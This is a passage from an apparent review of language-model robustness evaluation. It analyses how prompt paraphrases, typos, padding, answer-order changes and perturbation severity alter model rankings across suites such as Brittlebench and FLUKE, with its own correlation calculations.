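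Models favour different answer positions, so putting every correct answer in the same position raises some scores and lowers others. Llama 2 7B scored 41.8% on the original test, 66.4% when the answer was always A, and 23.4% when it was always D. Its chat version fell from 46.4% to 30.8% when the answer was always A, but rose to 69.4% when it was always B. These figures are extremes, because no ordinary benchmark puts every answer in the same position. Smaller edits to the prompt had little effect on the ranking. Tau stayed above 0.9 when Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the instructions or wrote "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

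*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) kept the test items unchanged and paraphrased the instructions. Its main experiments covered 16 open models on ten simple word tasks from LMENTRY, such as writing a word that doesn't contain a given letter. They also covered 11 of those models on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard. Each task had roughly 200 paraphrased instructions that a person had checked.

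Kendall's W, which summarises agreement among all the rankings, is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when they have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. With this many rankings, W almost equals the average Spearman correlation between two of them, so two wordings of the same LMENTRY instruction typically produced quite different rankings. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5 Large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5 XL by 46.

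Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of instructions with a negative tau. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 200 instructions make 19,900 pairs and each accuracy came from only 100 test items. With that many pairs and so few items, the most extreme pair would show poor agreement even if typical agreement were decent.

Rankings can also change with the instructions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares three prompts that differ in how specific they are. Tau between the rankings from different prompts averaged 0.615 on individual metrics and was 0.683 for the overall score. Models often swapped places in the middle of the ranking, while the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart. However, these prompts differ by more than a paraphrase, because a more specific prompt gives a model extra guidance.

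### Why some rankings hold and others don't

Suppose model X scores higher than model Y on the clean test. Y overtakes X only if the difference between their drops is larger than the gap between their clean scores:

drop of X − drop of Y > clean score of X − clean score of Y

The average drop doesn't appear in this condition. What matters is how unequal the drops are and how far apart the models started.

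The results of Kostić and colleagues contain a clear example of each outcome. GPT-5-Nano lost 10.2 points on MMLU with synonyms, more than any other model, but stayed in 14th place. The next model was 3.6 points behind and lost 9.7 points itself. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano lost only 2.1 points and fell from 8th to 12th. Four models had been within 0.4 points of it, and each lost 1.5 to 1.7 points. (These SQuAD figures use semantic answer similarity, a score that gives partial credit to differently worded answers.)

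Kostić and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on SQuAD and AMEGA to task complexity, but closely spaced scores explain it at least as well. The best 20 models span 29 points on MMLU but only 6 on SQuAD. SQuAD and AMEGA also have far fewer questions than MMLU, so their scores are noisier.

Noise alone can lower tau by a similar amount. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) compares the ranking of 14 open models on all 790 question pairs in a truthfulness benchmark with their rankings on random subsets of 476 pairs. Tau with the full ranking averaged 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.05, even though no wording changed. The comparison with SQuAD and AMEGA is rough, because Kostić and colleagues used the same questions before and after perturbation, which cancels some of the noise. Still, a tau of about 0.9 on a small benchmark is weak evidence that models differ in how well they handle rewording.

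A simple count of changed rankings can also mislead. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of six models in 63% of cases, but swapping just two adjacent models counts as a change and still leaves tau at 0.87.

The ranking on the original questions isn't necessarily the better one. *Position* (2025) describes tests of seven models on 20 perturbed versions of each question. Averaging over the versions gave narrower error bars than the original questions did. On one task, a small Qwen model and a small Gemma model each beat a larger model from the same family on the original questions but lost to it on the perturbed ones. Some of the reordering under perturbation may therefore correct errors in rankings based on a single wording of each question.

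### How much of the reordering comes from scoring

A model may also give the right answer in a form that the scoring software fails to recognise. If new instructions change how models phrase their answers, a strict scorer will record a drop in accuracy where there was none. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity earlier researchers reported.

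Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their wording, their option labels and how they asked for the answer. They first scored these benchmarks with a common method, comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. Then they used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each written answer matched the correct one. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates, for the same four open models under both methods.

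| Benchmark | Scored by option probabilities | Scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. Automatic scoring as such didn't cause the original spread. On the MATH benchmark, where the software could recognise equivalent expressions, the average correlation among all seven models was already 0.96 without a language model as judge.

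The judge seems reliable, since its decisions closely matched those of three human annotators. But better scoring didn't remove all the disagreement. The annotators also graded Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%, so the template affected whether the model answered the other 48% correctly. The correlations are also coarse, because with four models a single swap between neighbours lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.8.

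The scoring methods probably contributed to the reordering in the 2024 studies. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on BIG-bench Hard, and Alzahrani and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters. Hua and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from that period, and found that the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a language model judged the answers.

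However, the objection doesn't explain the results on answer order. The templates of Hua and colleagues never changed the order of the options, and a judge would still mark an answer wrong if the model picked A by default when A is incorrect. Strict scoring also doesn't explain the swaps on SQuAD and AMEGA, where Kostić and colleagues used scores that can credit differently worded answers.

### What two comparisons with the clean ranking imply about each other

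If two perturbed rankings cover the same models on the same benchmark, these coefficients set a minimum for how closely the two rankings agree. None of them directly measures this agreement, which is what matters when comparing robustness suites.

Suppose perturbation A reverses a share *a* of the pairs in the clean ranking, and perturbation B reverses a share *b*. The two perturbed rankings agree on any pair that both perturbations reverse or that neither reverses. They disagree only on pairs that exactly one reverses, so they disagree on at most *a* + *b* of all pairs. This is the triangle inequality applied to distances between rankings.

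Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs. It follows that

τ(A, B) ≥ τ(A, clean) + τ(B, clean) − 1

For synonyms and syntactic changes on MMLU, the minimum tau is 0.98 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.97. The table compares each benchmark's minimum with the actual tau, which we calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Minimum tau, synonyms against syntax | Actual tau |
|---|---|---|
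| MMLU | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| SQuAD | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| AMEGA | 0.76 | 0.88 |

On SQuAD, the actual value is close to the minimum because synonyms and syntactic changes mostly reversed different pairs of models. On AMEGA, about half of the pairs that changed order under one kind of edit also changed order under the other. Errors in the clean scores could cause this overlap, since a model that scored high by chance on the original questions would tend to fall under both kinds of edit.

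The minimum is useful only when both perturbed rankings stay close to the clean one. Shuffling the options produced a ranking with a tau of 0.564 with the clean ranking. If two perturbations each had that tau, the minimum tau between their rankings would be 0.13, so they could disagree on as many as 24 of the 55 pairs. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about 27.

Two perturbed rankings can each agree moderately with the clean ranking but not with each other. In the tests with a fixed answer position, the rankings for A and B had taus of 0.455 and 0.527 with the clean ranking, so the tau between them could be no lower than −0.02. We calculate from the published accuracies that it was in fact −0.02. Llama 2 7B came first of the 11 models when the answer was always A and last when it was always B.

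### The same order by accuracy, a different order by drop

In AgentPerturb, the rankings of the ten agents agreed more when based on perturbed score than on relative drop. Rewording produces a similar contrast. On MMLU, ranking 23 models by accuracy gives almost the same order under synonym substitutions as under syntactic changes (tau = 0.98). When we rank the models by their drop in accuracy instead, the two orders agree much less (tau = 0.33).

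Most of that remaining agreement comes from the four weakest models, which scored between 13% and 57% on the original questions. They had the least accuracy to lose and the four smallest drops under synonyms. Without them, tau between the drops is 0.03. Measurement error may partly explain this low tau, because 18 of the other 19 models lost between 1.4 and 2.4 points under syntactic changes, and small errors could reorder them. The accuracy rankings still agree because the gaps in accuracy between most models are much larger than the differences between their drops.

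Lunardi and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy. A weak model can be very consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more consistent (0.79).

Which models lose most can depend on the benchmark. Kostić and colleagues found that when words were replaced with synonyms, larger models tended to lose more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop) but less on AMEGA (−0.67). Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, was the only one whose MMLU accuracy rose, by 0.3 points from a clean score of 13.3%, but it had the largest drop on AMEGA, losing 4.0 of its 15.7 points.

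## Agreement across perturbation families and across suites

Brittlebench (Romanou et al.) applies four families of perturbation to the same models and questions, so we can compare how the families rank models. The rankings are nearly the same when the eight models are ranked by perturbed accuracy, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.90 between pairs of families, but the average is 0.02 when they are ranked by drop in accuracy. We calculated both averages, and the other correlations in this section unless we name a source.

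### How Brittlebench works

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models: Qwen 3 in three sizes (4B, 8B and 32B), Llama 3.1 in two (8B and 70B), and Llama 3.3 70B. The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. There are 15 edits:

- **Word-level noise:** typos, deleted function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
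- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added text:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** new words, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

The suite also has a brittleness score, which measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores then splits into two parts:

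total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The variance between questions is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The variance within questions is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance. For example, if a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in only two of four, the variance is 0.0625 between questions and 0.125 within them, so the brittleness score is two thirds.

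For most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance was between versions of the same question. For the two commercial models, the share was lower but still above a quarter. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares include any random variation between runs, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper limits.

They also point out that a harsher set of edits would raise the brittleness scores, so the scores can be used to compare models only within this suite. A score pooled over all the edits also can't show whether the perturbation families rank models the same way. Two models could have the same score even if one is sensitive to typos and the other to padding.

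### One edit at a time

The single edits that reordered the six open-weight models in 63% of cases varied widely in how much they changed the ranking. For prompts without worked examples, Romanou and colleagues report average Spearman correlations with the clean ranking from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. With six models, moving one model three places gives a correlation of roughly 0.63, while one or two swaps between neighbours give about 0.91.

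As with rewording, how much an edit reorders the models depends on how unequal the score drops are, so an edit can lower scores a lot without changing the ranking much. Typos lowered the scores of all six models by between 7.1 and 9.3 points, and the correlation with the clean ranking was 0.82. Line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 8.1 points but slightly raised the scores of two other models, and the correlation was much lower. Quotation marks lowered scores the most on average (11.2 points), but the drops ranged from 4.6 to 21.6 points, and the correlation was 0.67.

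Most of this reordering happens on individual benchmarks. When we average each model's accuracy over all six benchmarks, nine of the 15 edits leave the order of the six models unchanged, and each of the other six edits swaps one pair of adjacent models. Even line breaks, the edit with the lowest correlation, don't change the order of the averages. A perturbation is therefore likely to reorder these models on a single benchmark, but not to change their average ranking much.

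### Four families, four rankings by drop

The table shows each model's drop, in percentage points, under the most damaging edit in each family. Our ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the smallest drop. The last two columns average the drops across families, with and without padding.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | All four | Without padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
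| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 (1) | 1.87 (2) | 1.56 (4) | 0.38 (3) | 2.58 (1) | 2.81 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 (7) | 0.77 (1) | 4.75 (6) | 5.66 (8) | 5.13 (5) | 6.58 (7) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 (4) | 5.41 (3) | 0.83 (2) | 0.49 (4) | 3.57 (2) | 2.95 (2) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.50 (5) | 16.47 (7) | 0.95 (3) | 0.60 (5) | 6.63 (7) | 3.35 (3) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.27 (6) | 7.17 (5) | 0.79 (1) | 1.18 (7) | 4.60 (4) | 3.75 (5) |
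| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 (3) | 6.65 (4) | 1.88 (5) | 0.88 (6) | 4.23 (3) | 3.42 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 (2) | 10.51 (6) | 5.31 (7) | −0.01 (1) | 5.72 (6) | 4.13 (6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 (8) | 21.61 (8) | 14.78 (8) | 0.00 (2) | 11.45 (8) | 8.07 (8) |

GPT-5 has the smallest drop under padding and the largest under paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B comes last in three families and second in the other. Leaving padding out of the average moves Qwen 3 8B from seventh to third and GPT-5 from fifth to seventh. Claude Opus 4.5 stays first and Llama 3.1 8B stays last.

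We correlated each pair of families using three measures. The first column of results uses the drops in the table. The second uses the average drop over all edits in a family instead of the drop under the worst edit. The third uses accuracy under the worst edit.

| Families compared | Worst drop | Average drop | Perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level and padding | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
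| Word-level and added text | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Word-level and paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Padding and added text | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Padding and paraphrase | −0.48 | −0.62 | 0.86 |
| Added text and paraphrase | −0.45 | −0.19 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The high correlations for perturbed accuracy mostly reflect differences in clean accuracy, which ranges from 43.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 81.5% for Qwen 3 32B. Using relative instead of absolute drops doesn't restore the agreement, since the mean correlation for relative drops is only 0.10.

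### How firm the low correlations are

Eight models are too few to establish that any two families are unrelated. If two rankings were unrelated, their correlation would still fall between about −0.74 and 0.74 in 95% of cases. All six correlations in the first column are inside that range, but an observed value of 0.29 is also compatible with a true correlation of 0.8.

Removing one or two models can change these correlations substantially. Without GPT-5, the correlation between word-level noise and padding rises from 0.29 to 0.68. The two negative correlations come largely from the two Llama 3.1 models, which do badly under padding and added text but well under paraphrase. Without them, the correlations rise from −0.48 to −0.03 and from −0.45 to 0.26.

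GPT-5's results are also odd. Spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Ten of the 12 edits outside the padding family lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Such similar losses from different edits suggest a common cause unrelated to the particular edit, but one run per condition is not enough to check this. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and say its results are a lower bound. In a separate test, reasoning made little difference for Claude Opus 4.5, reducing its average drop from 2.79 points to 2.38.

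The paraphrase ranking is weaker evidence than the others. Seven of the eight drops are between about zero and 1.2 points, so small errors could reorder most of the models. The zeros for Llama 3.1 are really gains, because both models scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher under every paraphrase than on the original questions. (Entering the gains doesn't change the ranks.)

Adding worked examples to the prompt gives another check on the rankings. For the six open-weight models, we correlated the score drops without examples against the drops with them, within each perturbation family. The correlation was 0.77 for both padding and added text, 0.49 for word-level noise and −0.26 for paraphrase. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result under paraphrase without examples, but with them it lost 4.3 points, the most of the six. If adding a few examples changes a ranking this much, we can't expect it to agree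 with a ranking from another family.

Agreement between families also depends on how each family is scored. Word-level noise and added text correlate at 0.14 when we score each family by its worst edit, but at 0.93 when we average over all its edits. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has the smallest worst-case drop under word-level noise, but several milder edits in that family, such as merging words, hurt it more than they hurt most other models. Two suites with the same edits could therefore disagree if one reports the worst result and the other the average.

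Agreement between perturbation families also depends on the benchmarks used. In an extra test, Romanou and colleagues ran 12 of the edits on three of the benchmarks and added Mistral 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B. Across the 11 models, we calculate a correlation of −0.67 between the performance drops under word-level noise and those under padding. Mistral 8B had the smallest drop under word-level noise (2.8 points) and the largest under padding (17.7), while GPT-5 had the reverse. For the original eight models alone, the correlation is −0.55 on these three benchmarks and 0.29 on all six, so the added models are not the only reason for the change.

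These points don't justify using one perturbation family as a proxy for another. The true correlations may not be zero, but the measured ones change sign with the choice of models, benchmarks and scoring. A buyer who knows how much accuracy a model loses to typos therefore knows little about how much it would lose to stray quotation marks.

### Are the families the right groups?

If families are meaningful groups, edits from the same family should rank models more similarly than edits from different families. We calculated the correlation between drops for all 105 pairs of edits in Brittlebench. The average was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.04 for pairs from different families. As in AgentPerturb, errors in the shared clean scores push every correlation upward, so the low average for different families is stronger evidence that they rank models differently.

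The families differ a lot in how well they hold together:

| Family | Mean correlation between its edits |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.89 |
| Padding | 0.54 |
| Word-level noise | 0.37 |
| Added text | 0.19 |

Three models account for part of the agreement among paraphrases, because every paraphrase helped the two Llama 3.1 models and hurt GPT-5 most. Still, the agreement shows that correlations between performance drops can be high despite measurement noise.

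The low figure for added text comes from one edit, the added explanatory paraphrase, which seems to be in the wrong family. It ranks the models much as the ordinary paraphrases do, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.81, but it correlates at −0.21 with the persona edit and −0.05 with the emotional appeal. The persona edit and the emotional appeal correlate with each other at 0.83. How a developer sorts edits into families therefore affects how much the families seem to agree.

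Even within a sensible family such as padding, perturbations can have very different effects. Quotation marks lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 16.5 points, line breaks lowered it by 1.6, and spaces had no effect. The model ranked seventh under padding entirely because of quotation marks. A suite that padded prompts only with spaces would have ranked it third, behind Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Agreement is also mixed within word-level noise. Typos and runs of extra spaces have a correlation of −0.17, even though both would usually count as typing errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest drop of the eight models under typos but the second-largest under extra spaces.

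### Different failures behind the same drop

Two perturbation families may disagree because a drop in score doesn't measure the same thing in each. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original questions and 10.7% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Random guessing among four or five options would score higher than 10.7%. The scoring software accepted only answers inside the required tag, so the model probably often failed to put its answer there. Its large drop under padding may reflect failure to follow the answer format more than failure to understand the question. Hua and colleagues raised the same concern about earlier studies of prompt wording.

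The same family of edits can lower scores much more on programming tasks than on multiple-choice questions. Romanou and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Word-level noise reduced Llama's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the noise into their programs, for example by splitting a variable name in two, and the programs then failed to run. On multiple-choice questions, the same family of edits lowered each model's score by only about 7.5 points.

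The task can also change which model looks more robust. Under padding, Qwen 3 32B lost slightly less than Llama 3.3 70B on the multiple-choice questions (5.4 points against 6.7) and less on HumanEval (6.5 against 10.8). On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Qwen lost 44.6 points and Llama 4.5. Adding text to the GSM8K problems lowered Qwen's score by 11.3 points and raised Llama's by 11.8. Llama would rank well ahead in a suite of mathematics problems, but the two would be close in a suite of multiple-choice questions.

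### Suites disagree about which edits do most harm

In Brittlebench, the average worst-case drop over the eight models is 1.1 points for paraphrase and 8.1 for word-level noise. By contrast, Ackerman and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing the question lowered performance more than superficial edits did on all three of their datasets.

Results from a third suite agree with those of Ackerman and colleagues. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applies 17 tests based on features of language, from spelling and capital letters to negation, casual style and Singaporean English. It tests eight models, from BERT to GPT-5, on tasks such as sentiment analysis and named entity recognition. GPT-4o wrote the edits and people checked them. Overall, fluent changes to syntax or style hurt performance more than corruptions such as flipped letters.

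Severity may explain part of the conflict. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, while FLUKE discards edits that change more of a text than intended. A model can therefore seem robust to typos in FLUKE and fragile to them in Brittlebench without either suite being wrong. The paraphrases may also differ, as Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made their questions easier by standardising the language.

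FLUKE also shows that results depend heavily on the task. Otmakhova and colleagues describe the results for named entity recognition and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) as almost orthogonal. In an earlier version of the study, with six models, changing capital letters significantly hurt BERT, GPT-2, T5 and Llama on entity recognition, which makes sense because capital letters are a strong clue that a word is a name. The same edit didn't significantly hurt any of the six on coreference.

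The coreference results are weak evidence that the models have different weaknesses on that task. Negation significantly hurt only GPT-4o, casual style only BERT, and Singaporean English only Llama, but each test had about 100 examples. Of the 102 comparisons between 17 tests and six models, five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about five. Two of these were also significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce about one. On entity recognition, 17 of the 96 comparisons we could count were significant, far more than expected by chance.

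FLUKE's scoring makes it hard to compare with other suites. Its main score counts how often a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so improvements count against the model. Replacing familiar names with names from less represented regions often made entities easier to find. FLUKE would count that as instability, while a suite that measures performance drops would record a gain. Some FLUKE edits, especially negation, also change the correct answer. FLUKE updates those answers, but these edits test whether a model notices a change in meaning rather than whether it ignores a harmless edit.

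### The case that all perturbations are alike

Contrary to Brittlebench, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that different types of perturbation are largely equivalent and may just be different ways of adding noise to a task. As evidence, it cites ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where no single perturbation was consistently harder than the rest.

Two perturbations can do equal damage on average and still rank models differently, so the choice of suite can matter. In Brittlebench, word-level noise and padding caused similar average drops, 8.1 and 8.8 points, but losses varied much more between models under padding. They ranged from 0.8 to 21.6 points, compared with 6.5 to 9.4 under word-level noise.

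All four perturbation families in Brittlebench rank the models in nearly the same order by perturbed accuracy, as one would expect if each family simply added noise to a ranking of ability. The rankings differ more across families when models are ordered by how much accuracy they lose.

### Random edits and deliberate attacks

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random edits with a deliberate attack on four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, all old or small models. The attack, HotFlip, uses the model's own gradients to choose harmful replacement words or word fragments. For every replacement it made, Chan and colleagues made a random one at the same position in a second copy of the text. This controls for the number and position of replacements, which published leaderboards don't do.

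Each model was scored by its loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text. The attack raised the average loss more than random replacements did for all six models. We then used the published losses to rank the models under the attack and under random replacements. With up to 5% of the text replaced, the two rankings were identical. With up to 30% replaced, the correlation between them was −0.37, and GPT-2 XL had the lowest loss under random replacements but only the fourth-lowest under the attack.

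The perfect agreement at 5% probably reflects ability more than robustness. At that level, the larger model in each family always had the lower loss, and both Qwen models beat all the GPT-2 models. The reversal at 30% also needs caution because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 tokenize text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. Replacing 30% of a text at random also destroys much of its meaning, so it is not strictly a perturbation.

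Chan and colleagues also compared the two model families under six types of random edit, after subtracting the loss on clean text. When random characters replaced 30% of the originals, GPT-2's loss rose 0.70 less than Qwen's, but the text it then generated changed slightly more. When word fragments were shuffled, Qwen did better on both measures at every level tested. Chan and colleagues conclude that the results don't support a single robustness ranking of the two families. They don't report how uncertain the differences in loss are, and the two families cover different model sizes, with more sizes in the GPT-2 family.

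### Comparing whole kinds of test

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) compared broader kinds of robustness tests on more than 20 models. It used test sets from a different source than the training data, deliberately difficult "challenge sets", CheckList, adversarial attacks, and contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to a question that usually change its answer.

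These tests led to different conclusions about similar models. In 14 pairings of training data with test data from another source, at least one model scored above 90% on the standard test and at most 3 points lower on the other, which suggests that robustness was no longer a problem there. But on CheckList, models with high standard scores still failed simple tests. All 19 models trained to recognise duplicate questions scored above 89% on the standard test, but their CheckList scores went as low as 51%. On seven of the 53 CheckList tests for this task, no model scored above 60%.

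Scores also differed between challenge sets for the same task, natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Among models that scored at least 85% on standard data, the best score was 97.9% on Breaking NLI and 49.6% on the hardest part of ANLI.

Gupta and colleagues don't rank the models separately for each kind of test. They ran the contrast sets mainly on one model, Flan-T5-11B, because covering all 19 models would have meant training 570 versions. They also found that the usual way of measuring adversarial attacks exaggerates their success, so a ranking based on published attack results might not have been trustworthy. The results show that a model can pass one kind of robustness test and fail another, but they don't show how closely the kinds of test agree on which model is best.

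### What can be said about whole suites

The direct way to measure agreement between two suites, such as TextFlint and Robustness Gym, is to run the same models through both and correlate the results. Romanou and colleagues compare what Brittlebench and 11 earlier works cover and how they analyse results, but not how they rank models. They classify TextFlint as covering word-level edits, paraphrases and task-specific changes, and PromptBench as covering changes to instructions, so the two share no perturbation family. Any agreement between their model rankings would therefore be agreement across families.

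We can approximate such a comparison by splitting Brittlebench into two artificial suites with two families each. There are three ways to do this. The table shows how well the two halves agree on the eight models.

| First suite | Second suite | Correlation by drop | Correlation by perturbed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level and paraphrase | Padding and added text | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Word-level and padding | Added text and paraphrase | 0.29 | 0.83 |
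| Word-level and added text | Padding and paraphrase | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Combining families improves agreement a little, raising the average correlation by drop from 0.02 for single families to 0.38 here. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first in both halves of the first and third splits, and Llama 3.1 8B ranks last in both halves of the second and third. The middle of the ranking is less consistent. In the second split, Qwen 3 8B ranks seventh in one half and second in the other.

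These artificial libraries share the same questions, scoring software and clean results. Two real libraries would differ in tasks, severity and scoring, which would probably lower the agreement further. But a library with dozens of edits depends less on any single one, which could make its ranking steadier. The split can't show which effect would be larger. It does suggest that a high correlation between two suites by perturbed accuracy would be unsurprising, and that the correlation by drop could range from weak to fairly strong, depending on which families each suite contains.

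## How the choice and strength of perturbations change the order

Robustness tests labelled "typos" can differ in which words they misspell, how they misspell them, how many errors they add, which parts of the prompt they leave unchanged and how they combine the results. Each of these choices can favour a different model.

### From "add typos" to an altered prompt

The first decision is what counts as a typo. HELM offers two edits, which Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, part of its documentation, describes. "Typos" replaces random letters with neighbouring keys, while "misspelling" replaces whole words with common misspellings from a list. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, introduced a toolkit called RobTest, whose typo test deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats letters. The *perturber* library has an edit called "typos" and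 another called "realistic_typos", which also includes phonetic spellings, merged words and stray capitals. The published examples look quite different:

| Edit | Published example |
|---|---|
| HELM, "typos" | Aftrr theif marriage, she started a close collaboration with Karcelas. |
| HELM, "misspelling" | Aready, the new product is not availible. |
| RobTest, "Typo" | I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy. |
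| *perturber*, "realistic_typos" | Whaft best describeSS skin? |

Even two versions of the same rule can differ in strength. HELM adapted its keyboard edit from NL-Augmenter but changed the keyboard map so that only directly adjacent keys can replace a letter and a letter can no longer replace itself. The older map left some of the selected letters unchanged, so the same nominal rate produced fewer errors.

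The error rate can be set per letter, per word or per text. A 10% chance of an error in each letter gives a five-letter word a 41% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% if the rate is set per word. HELM's misspelling edit works per word, with a 10% chance in its standard mix of edits, but it can change only words on its list. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, instead allowed one to four edits per text, whatever its length. One typo affects 20% of the words in a five-word question but only 0.5% of those in a 200-word review.

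Some software also varies the perturbation rate at random. The example in *Text Perturbators*, a guide to the InSynth library, draws the typo probability from a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About one in six draws is above 40%, and about as many are below zero.

Tests also differ in which parts of the text they change. When Moradi and Samwald inserted or deleted letters, they left the first and last letters of each word unchanged. In a test on ARC-Challenge, Tran altered only the questions, not the answer options. HELM lowercases the reference answers as well as the input, so a model doesn't lose credit for answering in lowercase.

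Finally, the random seed determines which words get errors. Suppose two teams use the same code to misspell 10% of words, but with different seeds. On average, each team will alter only 10% of the words the other alters. A typo in "chemical" may matter more than one in "the", so the two teams can get different results on the same question. These differences tend to average out over thousands of questions, but they can reorder closely matched models on a small test.

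### The case for shared definitions

Tran built *perturber* so that results from different studies could be compared. The library gives each perturbation a fixed name, definition and list of settings. These settings include the seed, which defaults to zero.

Tran's realistic typos lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by an average of 2.3 points, while open-weight models lost 7 to 9 points to typos in Brittlebench. The two studies also differed in their typos, typo frequency, questions and scoring, so the smaller drop doesn't show that Tran tested more robust models.

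Tran checked that edits made without a language model give identical output every time, in 20 repeats across five seeds. The library can also run ten edits from the original Brittlebench code, so users can compare a rewritten edit with the original character by character. Separate checks on whether the edits preserved meaning found two defects in the library's own transformations, which Tran corrected but doesn't describe. A similar defect in a script written for a single study could easily go unnoticed.

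Shared definitions solve only part of the problem, because Tran deliberately leaves the choice of perturbations to the user. Two teams could run *perturber* with different edits and severities and get different rankings. Paraphrases and other edits written by a language model can also vary from one run to the next. Tran evaluated the software rather than any models' robustness, so whether sharing it would make rankings agree more remains untested.

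### When a stronger edit reverses the order

A severity curve shows a model's accuracy as an edit gets stronger. If two models' curves cross, the better model depends on the severity that a suite happens to use. In the simplest case, each model loses accuracy at a steady rate, and the curves cross at

crossing point = (clean accuracy of X − clean accuracy of Y) ÷ (loss rate of X − loss rate of Y)

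Suppose model X scores 90% on clean text and loses 0.8 points for each 1% of words misspelled, while model Y scores 84% and loses 0.4. Their scores are equal when 15% of words are misspelled. X leads 82% to 80% in a suite that misspells 10% of words, and Y leads 76% to 74% in one that misspells 20%.

Moradi and Samwald found such crossings among the leading models of their time. They tested four models on five tasks with up to four edits per text. The table shows the average drop on sentiment analysis over seven types of word-level edit, such as repeating a word or changing a verb's tense. Our ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the smallest drop.

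| Model | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 10.0 (1) | 12.4 (1) | 14.3 (2) | 15.6 (2) |
| BERT | 11.0 (2) | 13.5 (3) | 15.1 (4) | 16.7 (4) |
| ELMo | 11.2 (3) | 13.8 (4) | 14.9 (3) | 16.1 (3) |
| RoBERTa | 11.5 (4) | 12.9 (2) | 14.2 (1) | 14.8 (1) |

RoBERTa has the largest drop with one edit and the smallest with three or four. Kendall's tau between the rankings for one edit and four edits is −0.33. The ranking by perturbed accuracy changes much less, because only RoBERTa and XLNet swap places. (These are our calculations.)

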